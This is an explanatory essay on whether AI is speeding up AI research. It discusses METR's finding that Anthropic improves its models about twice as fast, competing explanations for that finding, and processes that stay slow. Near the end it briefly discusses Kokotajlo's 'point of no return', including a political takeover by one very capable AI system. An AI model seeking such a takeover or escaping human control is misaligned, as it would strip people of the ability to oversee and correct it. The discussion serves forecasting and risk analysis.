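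Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, that 1% more capable AI adds 0.8% to research effort, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1.5% better. Multiplying these effects gives 0.6, so a 10% gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of 6%, then 3.6%, and the effect dies away. Automating all of the research wouldn't necessarily change this, because ideas could still get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

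Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the product reaches 1 when each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggested about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At 15 ECI points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold annual increase in productivity, and 15% to about eightfold.

The shortfall corresponds to a product of about 0.6. Forethought's r combines essentially the same links, because Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much research labour it supplies. Their median estimate of r was 1.2, twice as high. Both estimates can be right, because theirs applies after AI has taken over all the research, while the September figure applies to a period when people still did much of it.

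AI can have a large effect even when the product is below 1, because companies keep adding staff and chips, and feedback amplifies what those inputs achieve. In the long run, a product of 0.6 makes algorithms improve at least 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without the loop. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade without those added inputs. A forecaster who extrapolates from this doubling to an ever-shorter doubling time must also assume that the product will pass 1.

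Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per ECI point has been rising, and Lifland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from later evidence, but the calibration is very rough. The choice of capability also matters, because AI could get much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at other work. In that case, the date of a superhuman AI researcher would be little help in predicting when AI could do most office jobs.

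### Experiments and slow tasks

All these models need an assumption about what happens when research labour grows enormously but the supply of chips doesn't. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiment compute to 1, which means that more labour always helps, with no upper limit. The AI Futures Model treats the two as slight complements, so adding more of one helps less unless the other grows too.

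The table shows how much faster research goes if experiment compute stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight:

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 1 | σ = 0.85 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 100 | 10× | 6.3× | 2.0× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 12× | 2.0× |
| Any amount | No limit | 51× | 2× |

The AI Futures Model's usual setting is close to the middle column. Under that assumption, the research multiplier could not reach 250 unless labour also became better at choosing experiments, an improvement the table doesn't include.

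Data from 2026 can rule out only the most severe bottleneck. If Cotra is right that algorithmic progress at Anthropic has sped up by 2.5 to 3 times, then σ can't be as low as 0.5, because at that value no amount of labour would more than double the speed of progress. But the first two columns barely differ when labour grows tenfold, which is about the most anyone has observed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That is good evidence for the next few doublings of labour, but not for a thousandfold increase. Direct attempts to measure σ have been inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

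Another objection comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up only part of a process. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also reduce how often researchers need to do the slow task. If AI chooses experiments from which researchers learn twice as much, progress doubles even if each experiment takes as long as before. In their small survey of people who had worked at leading AI companies, the median answer was that a company of only its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one of its median researchers. Better choices of experiments alone would make it about three times as fast.

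This reply works for experiments, but less well for steps that every new generation of models has to go through. AI 2027 allows less than four months to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher, and a single training run of the usual three to four months would take up nearly all of that. The first versions of the AI Futures Model left out the time needed to retrain models with new methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added this time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its three forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that unknown serial steps would stretch the takeoff to at least six months, however fast a takeoff the model predicted.

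Davidson and Houlden also tested retraining, and it barely changed their results. In their variant, a company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models, so each run takes half as long whenever the pace of software progress doubles. This is possible in principle because a more efficient method needs fewer operations, but it assumes that companies can keep shortening runs without losing the improvements they were trying to add.

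Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem in the algorithms themselves. Suppose that training involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. A multiplier measured during such a spurt would give much too early a date.

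### Could a software explosion stop early?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that any software explosion is likely to be short. They think r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data, and that if it started above 1 it would soon fall. A software explosion would then improve algorithmic efficiency less than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden would count that as less than one year of progress, because effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, and their median estimate of the distance to the ceiling is eleven years. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company could make progress at several times the old pace for a few months, then slow to a pace set mainly by its supply of chips. Fast progress in 2026 could therefore still be followed by a long wait for full automation.

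Researchers who share this view tend to build models with a lower ceiling. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, limits software to 10,000 times its present efficiency by default, while the limit in Davidson's 2023 model is a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low. They also think that most estimates of r miss part of the benefit of new methods, because they measure how efficiently those methods reach an old level of performance but leave out any new abilities. That criticism has some merit, but accounting for new abilities would make r harder to measure, since there is no obvious way to convert a new ability into an equivalent number of additional AI workers.

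Erdil and Barnett also argued that AI might automate AI research only after it had automated most other work, because research requires a broad range of skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies had strong incentives to automate their own research first and plenty of data to do it with, and that coding was already proving easier to automate than most jobs. Events since then favour the reply, at least for the coding part of research. They don't settle the argument about r, because both sides would expect a high multiplier in one year at the start of an explosion. The amount of extra progress before the pace drops back would distinguish the two views. Erdil and Barnett's view implies less than a year's worth, while Davidson and Houlden's implies probably more than three years' worth.

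## How fast is AI research moving now compared with past years?

When a forecaster converts years of progress into dates, errors in the estimated starting pace change the date most. The most detailed public estimate of the current pace covers only Anthropic. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic kept much of the evidence for both claims out of the published version.

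### What METR saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Together they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let its staff use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

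*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the records METR reviewed, including benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR, which adds measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR still got more access than it expected.

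Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

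The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so something they saw changed their minds. The published numbers alone leave a very wide range, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

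### Two years of progress in one

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch AI's public data, but few results link the two sets, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable with a public ECI score.

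To look for a change of pace, one fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one on each side of a break, and divides their slopes:

acceleration = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it

METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Figures in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that reanalyses METR's chart, imply a recent rise of about 29 points a year, so the earlier rise must have been about 15 points a year. At the new rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

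The reference period for those years is March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) and others shortened this to a comparison with a year ago, which is slightly misleading because the faster trend had already begun by November 2025.

METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and kept any release delays from distorting the measured rate of progress. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart and the second scores 10 points higher, a gain of 20 points a year. If safety checks delay the second release by two months, the release dates would suggest a gain of only 15 points a year.

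The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is the problem of unequal steps on a capability scale, and it matters here because an estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

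A sudden doubling of the pace would be hard to hide by stretching the scale, so the low end of that range suggests that the scores can't rule out a more gradual speedup. This problem will probably get worse because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer hard tasks to determine where its best models fall on the scale.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading.

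After considering all the evidence, including the redacted material, most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the reference period. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results, and METR is unsure how far gains on them carry over to open-ended work.

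### Separating the causes

Increasing a company's training compute can accelerate AI progress only if the compute's growth rate rises. If compute grows fourfold every year, it adds the same number of orders of magnitude each year, and the old trend line already includes that contribution. METR examined Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration. This is the firmest of METR's causal claims, because compute is easy to count and METR had the records.

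Likewise, Anthropic has been hiring throughout, so hiring helps explain the acceleration only if it sped up too. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher's favoured explanation appears in the published version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. It thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. Brinsa relays one researcher's account that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI people try far more ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions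 to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life", so most of AI's effect must come from helping people.

Cotra points out that METR's reasons for the attribution are redacted. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the full report.) Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, though they can use it in calculations.

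The calculation turns METR's two estimates into a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance alone raises the pace. Count the old pace as 1. The acceleration adds 0.9, and AI is responsible for 80% of that:

progress multiplier = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used to update their forecast. One could also argue that causes multiply instead of adding, so that AI's part is 1.9^0.8. That gives 1.67, so the method of division barely matters. The two inputs matter much more:

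| Pace compared with the reference period | AI causes half the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9× | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8× | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

The three rows use METR's all-developer ratio, METR's main estimate and the top of METR's interval. The top left value would not have surprised many people. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

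The formula also mixes two periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026, and AI's share was almost certainly smaller at the start. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from before the announcement of Claude Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. If all research labour sped up by as much as engineering did, then under Cotra's simple model, with compute and algorithms contributing equally, an uplift of 1.4 would raise the total pace by 9% and one of 1.6 by 13%. AI would then have supplied only about a tenth of a 90% acceleration in January.

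If AI's contribution grew from about 0.1 to 0.7 during 2026 while the AECI line stayed straight, the contribution of everything else must have shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2. A one-off improvement that wore off as AI's contribution grew would explain this, but the timing would be a coincidence. Perhaps the line wasn't straight. dprkay guesses that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would fit METR's account of the causes better than a constant 1.9 does, but there are too few models to tell.

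### Anthropic's own estimate

Three months before METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate and no longer captured further gains.

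METR read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

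METR has a point, because a central estimate just under 2, with errors of several tenths either way, is weak evidence for a flat statement that the figure hasn't reached 2. Anthropic could answer that it expected the true number to be lower. That is a reason to prefer the cautious wording, but not to leave out the uncertainty.

Anthropic's estimate compares its research with what would have happened without AI, so the most comparable figure derived from METR's assessment is the multiplier of 1.7, not 1.9. Anthropic's estimate is close to that figure, given the errors in both, but they don't strongly confirm each other because both draw on Anthropic's internal data and the impressions of its staff.

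METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It disagreed about how close those models had come to Anthropic's early warning threshold, concluding that they had plausibly crossed it.

The disagreement dates back to METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on later evidence, such as its own evaluations. By August, acceleration before full automation had become the main thing to measure.

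Anthropic's other published figures from 2026 also rose. In April, the company described AI as "well short" of doubling its progress. In the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz cites, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Some of that rise may reflect better measurement, since Anthropic was also learning how to estimate the figure.

### One break for each company

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed but doubts that coding agents were the cause. The argument starts from the two separate breaks in the public ECI, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. For both companies, progress looks roughly linear before the break and again after it.

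The usual explanation for OpenAI's break is large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Nobody credited AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much. On this view, the simplest account of Anthropic's break is that the company got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before, as it would be if reinforcement learning had doubled its pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025.

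This account would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. The reference period starts in March 2024, so most of it comes after OpenAI's break, and pooling the companies makes the old pace look faster and the change smaller.

One objection is that Anthropic released a model with reasoning training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The argument holds only if there was a second, much larger step in reinforcement learning later that year. That may well have happened, but nostalgebraist infers it from the shape of the trend.

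METR's finding about compute rules out the version of the argument in which Anthropic began to increase its total training compute faster. It doesn't rule out a shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning within the same total. METR also saw data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That conclusion should carry some weight, but the reasons for it are redacted, so readers have to take it on trust.

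nostalgebraist probably has the better explanation of how the acceleration began. An AI model can't speed up the research that produced it, so any help with the models of late 2025 came from weaker predecessors, and estimates of engineering speed in early 2026 were still modest. METR itself doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration at that point. It's less clear why the pace has stayed high since. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes so much training compute that its share may be impossible to double again, in which case this source of growth should be running out. But OpenAI's faster trend lasted well beyond its own break, so the boost from reinforcement learning doesn't have to fade within a year.

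OpenAI's published data on its research gives more direct evidence about AI assistance. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that this data should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so AI should be speeding up both companies. OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

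That is a fair reason not to treat token use or code as progress, but it is weaker evidence about progress itself. The supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, and AI might help researchers choose better experiments instead of running more. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell much faster in 2026, although gw attributes that to a backlog of human research and unused compute.

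### A jump or a steeper line

The break in Anthropic's trend may also come partly from a single family of models. Early in 2026 the company finished Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a family larger than Opus, which had been its largest. A one-time jump like this can look like a faster trend. For example, if a company usually gains 15 points a year and a much larger model adds a further 14 once, its scores rise by 29 points that year. That looks like almost double the old pace, but the next year's gain is 15 points again.

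Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate never changed. The unreleased models are the main evidence against this. Anthropic had earlier published an AECI ratio of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were added. If there had only been a jump, each further model should have moved the measured slope back towards the old rate.

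The data still allow a jump and a steeper line together. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a faster trend fits quite well. These are the ratios from the various fits:

| How the lines are drawn | Pace after ÷ pace before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, no jump | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos with a new slope | 1.63 |
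| dprkay, new slope starting ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

The ten-week delay is a sensible refinement, because any research speedup from a better model can't show in the scores until people have learned to use the model and trained something with the results. The exact start changes the answer only a little here (1.63 against 1.69), but allowing for a jump changes it more. With METR's 80%, a ratio of 1.63 gives a progress multiplier of 1.5 instead of 1.7.

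The measured rate also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out Mythos, the remaining models' recent scores rose 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay partly attributes the faster rise to distillation, since Anthropic can now use Mythos to train its smaller models. If so, some of their progress is catch-up and is weak evidence of how fast the frontier is moving.

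dprkay thinks METR's confidence about training compute could refer only to the change in slope, which would leave a jump possible. If Mythos Preview kept to the company's compute trend, then Opus 4.7, which is much weaker, was probably trained with far less compute than the trend allowed. A fit that treats the Opus models as the frontier would then put the jump in the wrong place, and it would be hard to tell how much of the gain came from better methods.

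### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, using 15 points a year as the old pace and 29 as the recent one:

| Main cause | Anthropic's next models | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| One larger family of models | Return to about 15 points a year | No common pattern |
| Scaled-up reinforcement learning | Stay near 29 until the gains run out | One break each, at different dates |
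| AI assistance | Rise above 29 as the models improve | A new break wherever good coding agents are in heavy use |

Over six months, the first row implies a gain of 7 or 8 points and the second a gain of 14 or 15, a difference that should be visible. dprkay points to pairs of models on METR's chart that appear to be earlier and later versions of the same model. The two versions in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The second and third rows are harder to tell apart, because AI assistance would also produce a steady line if ideas get harder to find as fast as AI improves.

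OpenAI offers a better test of those two. Reinforcement learning has already caused one break in its ECI trend, so a second would be difficult to explain without AI assistance or some other new cause. No second break has appeared so far.

Anthropic could resolve much of the remaining question by publishing two sets of figures it already has: the training compute of each model, including unreleased ones, and the share of that compute used for reinforcement learning. A sharp rise in that share in the second half of 2025 would support nostalgebraist's view, while a Mythos model well above the compute trend would be evidence of a jump. The company could publish both sets relative to an undisclosed starting value, which would show changes in growth without revealing the size of any training run.

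Neither series would measure AI's contribution directly. To do that, Anthropic would have to limit the use of AI in some of its research. For example, it could give randomly chosen teams only year-old models and compare their efficiency gains with those of the other teams. Even a few months of this would set back a company in a race. The experiment would also tend to understate AI's effect, because the teams with older models would still benefit from the other teams' discoveries.

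## What still moves at calendar speed?

Anthropic's research may be moving twice as fast as it did, but Americans will still choose their next president in November 2028. AI can multiply research labour, but building a factory or passing a law takes about as long as it did before AI could write code. This is the main reason to keep dates in a forecast. At the old pace, a milestone "two years of progress" away would come after an election due in one year. At five times that pace, it would arrive in less than five months.

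### Factories, trials and terms of office

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can go up much faster. In 2024 xAI got one with 100,000 AI chips running in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

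Physical experiments are hard to rush too. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing then took until December, even in an emergency, so instant design work would have saved only a few days.

This table converts some calendar durations into years of AI progress, assuming that the process itself doesn't speed up:

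| Process | Calendar years | Years of progress at twice the old pace | At five times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Moderna's vaccine, from genome to US authorisation | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 | 6.6 | 16 |
| US presidential term | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| US electrician's apprenticeship | 4–5 | 8–10 | 20–25 |
| TSMC's first Arizona plant | 4.5 | 9 | 22.5 |
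| Typical US power project, from grid request to operation | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Some of these durations are more flexible than others. Legislatures can hurry when they have to. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion roughly a week after senators introduced it. An election date set by a constitution is much harder to move, and an apprentice still needs time to practise.

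AI might eventually speed up construction too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots build more robots, factories and power plants. They expect it to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. The AI Futures Model leaves out any unusual speed-up in chip production. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead judged that including one would make it quite unlikely for AI to take more than five years to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything.

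### What AI researchers expect to hold them back

Even inside an AI company, some work would be hard to speed up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined an automated company like the one in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with 900 times as much cognitive labour as before, except that its computing power kept growing at the recent rate.

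The interviewers asked how long various amounts of ordinary progress would take in this scenario. The last column divides one by the other:

| Researcher | Progress at the old pace | Time after automation | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5× |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5× |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
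| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10× |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One pointed out that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue. The biggest speedup would come in small experiments, where most of the time goes into writing the code. But some methods work only at large scale. Training a model on human feedback, for example, helps GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2, and a team that tested it only on small models could have discarded it.

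Researcher 4's figures suggest that the easy gains would run out. The first three years' worth of progress would take under four months, but the next seven years' worth would take about three years, a little over twice the old pace. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the opposite, with the average pace higher over longer periods.

The researchers disagreed even more about how much better management could speed up a project without more chips. Researcher 5 thought that sharing people and chips better between teams would speed it up by 5%, while researcher 3 guessed 10-fold to 100-fold. Another researcher worried that robotics and fusion research need data from the physical world, which arrives very slowly compared with the speed of AI thought, and suggested putting the extra thinking into laboratories designed to return results quickly.

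The sample is only five people, found through professional contacts, and Forethought warns that they probably represent those who expect fast progress. The lowest estimate already looks too low, because METR's assessment implies that AI alone multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7 in October 2026, while people still did much of the work. The highest estimate is a guess about conditions nobody has observed.

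### Fewer days for each year of progress

If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology will speed up much more than people will. They call this asymmetric acceleration and compare it to technology keeping its usual pace while people slow down. If technology moves ten times as fast, the effect on decisions is like living through the twentieth century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

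The arithmetic is simple:

days available per year of progress = 365 ÷ pace of progress

At the old pace, a government has 365 days to absorb each year of progress. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR measured at Anthropic, it has 192 days, and at a fivefold pace it has 73. At a fivefold pace, a legislature that takes two years to pass a law would be voting on rules based on evidence that was ten years of progress out of date, rather than two.

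Legislators had this problem even when AI progressed more slowly. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during negotiations.

Less time can also change what people decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

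They forecast that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. In their model, that requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort. They accept that drug trials and other slow experiments would hold some fields back, but argue that fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could still raise the average enough to meet the forecast.

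That reply defends the forecast but makes "years of progress" harder to use as a unit. If software advances ten years while medicine advances two, a government has no single number to plan around. The acceleration might overwhelm its AI regulator while its drug regulator barely notices it.

AI can summarise evidence, draft laws and test them for loopholes, which could help governments think faster too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal. But someone still has to read the advice, and elected members still have to agree. The mismatch argument seems strongest for decisions that need broad consent and weakest for technical ones that a government can delegate.

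### Measuring time in economic growth

Measuring in units of economic growth is a possible compromise between calendar time and research units, because output rises when people put new technology to use. The economist Robin Hanson suggested it for the same reason other forecasters avoid dates. People who expect a speed-up, but don't know when, will give nearly the same date for very different events, because they would expect all of those events soon after the speed-up begins.

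Hanson (2020), in *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units*, asked Twitter users how much the world economy would grow before each of 20 events. At its average growth rate from 1966 to 2018, the economy grows about 100-fold every 104 years. According to the median answers, four of the events, including AI earning nine times as much as people do, would come after the economy had grown roughly 670-fold to 1,350-fold. At that rate, they would happen between 2165 and 2181.

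Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 think the world economy will have grown by only a few percent by then. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because AI could match the best researchers long before it earns most of the world's income. Still, such a large gap shows that economic growth and AI capability may be only loosely connected.

Hanson also describes the past in economic doublings. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* presents his theory that history consists of a few long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt changes. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunters. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each change made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Another jump of that size would cut the 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three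 months, though the article gives a week to a month.

The prediction depends heavily on the model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two versions to estimates of world output over two million years, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. The version he preferred implied that the next economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the other gave a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In the forum thread *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a model of this kind wrote that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

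Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a more gradual acceleration. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200 and 100, until one that ended in 1975 took 15 years. Growth then slowed, and he counted more than 20 years for the doubling that began in 1995. A reader objected that official figures show output more than doubling between 1995 and 2014. Christiano replied that he had used a series that leaves out the benefit of new kinds of goods, because it allows a better comparison with distant centuries. That would be a serious omission for AI, since many of its benefits may come as new products.

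### Four years before one year

Christiano uses doublings of economic output as a test of how suddenly advanced AI arrives. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his February 2018 version, in which a slow takeoff means that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year.

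AI Impacts looked for cases in which the economy doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, where the records are poor. A fast takeoff would therefore have hardly any precedent, though machines that do research are also unprecedented.

"Slow" can be misleading here. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people perfectly and triples its output every year. This table works the example through, with human output fixed at 100:

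| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and even slight growth in human output would make this a full doubling. Output then doubles in a single year, so the scenario counts as a slow takeoff. Yet in year 2 AI adds only two percentage points to growth. Anyone relying on national accounts would have perhaps two years between the first unusual figure and an economy that doubles annually.

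### When output lags behind

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects that economic growth may come too late to be a useful measure. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI that can bring about that point may arrive at a different time from AI that can speed up the economy, and the two would take different amounts of time to have their effects.

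Economic effects depend on products, factories and customers, and on AI becoming cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a political takeover might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A company or government could also keep its best AI for itself, which would keep economic growth low.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching economic output would have noticed the change long after it was too late for many of the people it affected. Kokotajlo grants that other analogies exist, and that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. His case is strong against using output as an alarm, but weaker against using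 it to measure how far AI has changed ordinary life, which is what Christiano's doublings capture best.

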